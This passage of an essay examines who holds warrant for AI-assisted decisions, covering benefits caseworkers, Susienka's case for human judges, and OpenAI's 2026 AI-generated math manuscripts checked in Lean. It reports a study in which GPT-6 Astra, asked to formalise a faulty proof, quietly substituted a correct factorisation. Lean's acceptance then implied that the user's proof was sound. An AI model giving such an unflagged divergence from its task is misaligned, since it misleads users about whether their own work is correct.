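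Authorial warrant is less demanding than that. If the caseworker knew how accurate the score had been in similar claims, she could use it as evidence, as she could use the wristband. Her reason would then be the score together with its record of accuracy. But she would still know little about why this man had scored 31.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that some decisions call for a human decision-maker even if an AI system would reach the conclusion that human experts consider right. She is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to one another, such as doctors and patients or judges and defendants. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, she says that people are owed "recognition respect" simply because they are moral agents. A judge shows that respect by deciding on a prison sentence for this particular person, aware of what it will do to his life,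 and fails to show it by merely reporting a program's output, however accurate.

Susienka believes that decision-makers lose something too, because applying a law to individuals makes a person keep asking whether the law is good. In the benefits office, someone who has refused several people with two seizures a month may begin to doubt that only weekly seizures should qualify. If the software handled all those claims, perhaps nobody in the office would notice how harsh the rule was. She also doubts that adding a human who can override the system would be enough, partly because few people would use that power.

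She overstates the case against statistics when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with certain symptoms relapse has good reason to watch the next one closely. The doctor still needs to find out whether something about this patient makes him different. In the man's case, the neurologist's letter contained that kind of information.

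A caseworker could also bear the moral weight of a decision without having much warrant for it. She might be deeply troubled by a refusal but have misunderstood its medical basis, while a colleague who understood the file perfectly might not care what happened to the claimant. Susienka gives a reason to involve someone who takes the claimant seriously, but the claimant's benefit may depend more on whether that person has the right records.

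Susienka accepts that an AI system might sometimes be the best available option, and that someone who had experienced biased treatment might prefer one. She would leave the limits of a right to a human decision to public debate. Most claimants seem unlikely to choose an unaided caseworker if that means 114 more errors in every 1,000 claims. They might reasonably ask for a person who uses the tool, reads the file before refusing them and explains the refusal. This would address much of Susienka's concern while keeping the tool's accuracy.

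### Theorems that no human has followed

Mathematics is an unusually clear test of an author's warrant, because a proof is supposed to set out every reason for believing its conclusion. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

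Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If each of the 372 problems had one main result, about 156 results had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody could check them all by hand, but Appel and Haken had devised the strategy and could explain why those configurations were the ones to check. In OpenAI's manuscripts, the model produced the strategy as well.

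Who has warrant for such a theorem depends on which claim about it someone wants to defend.

| Claim | Who could defend it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement follows from the axioms | Anyone who runs Lean on the proof |
| The formal statement means the same as the theorem in English | A mathematician who compares the two, including the definitions |
| The written proof is correct | Someone who has followed it |
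| The model found the proof from a single prompt | OpenAI, until others can use the model |

A mathematician who has checked the first two claims is justified in believing the theorem, even if she has never read the proof. She relies on Lean as an instrument. Because Lean checks each step against fixed rules, she can say much more about why it is reliable than the caseworker could about her score. But she does not yet have authorial warrant for the written proof. If a student asked why its third step followed from the second, she would have to work that out.

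The written proof could even be wrong when the formal one is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That cannot be right, because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that her own proof was sound.

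In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the two. At one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one in the paper. OpenAI said that its models might have found two proofs. If so, mathematicians can be confident of the theorem, but nobody has established that the published explanation works.

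Readers have less evidence that the manuscripts without a Lean proof are correct. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 are about 2.4% of the collection, but that figure includes only faults that somebody had already found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

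OpenAI calls the manuscripts it released "raw research data", Infobae reports, and concedes that results without a formal proof may contain faults. Readers could still treat the release as OpenAI's assurance that the theorems are true, and send their objections to the company, but with these caveats OpenAI gives less assurance than a speaker does, in Moran's view, when telling someone something. OpenAI has promised quick corrections, so it accepts some responsibility for repairing the manuscripts, but it has not said that anyone there can defend each of them.

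Only OpenAI can currently defend its account of how the model found the results. It told Scientific American that nearly all the papers came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. If they are right, nobody at OpenAI could meet Mirończuk's test for conceptual framing, which is whether a person can claim the questions as their own.

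A model might be able to defend the proofs in a person's place, but Mirończuk says it cannot hold authorial warrant because it cannot understand, justify or defend claims. That now looks too sweeping as a description of what models can produce. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they were concerned about one part of the Navier–Stokes proof, it identified the difference between four and five derivatives, with page and line numbers, in less than three and a half minutes, where many mathematicians would have needed much longer.

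Still, the researchers did not rely on that answer alone. They examined the Lean code, traced the extra derivative to a difference in the method of proof, and explained why the resulting bound was weaker, so they can now defend the finding without the model. Someone who had only forwarded the model's answer would have had another output to check, and that answer might have merely reflected the concern the researchers had mentioned in their prompt. A model's defence of a claim can help a person acquire warrant only if she can assess that defence.

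How soon people can do that depends partly on the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited previous work better than others did. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted described publication as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the results and relate them to existing mathematics (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)).

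OpenAI has handled a later result differently. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. If its members can follow the argument, five people will be able to answer questions about it. Until they publish the proof, mathematicians will have to rely on the committee's word that it is correct.
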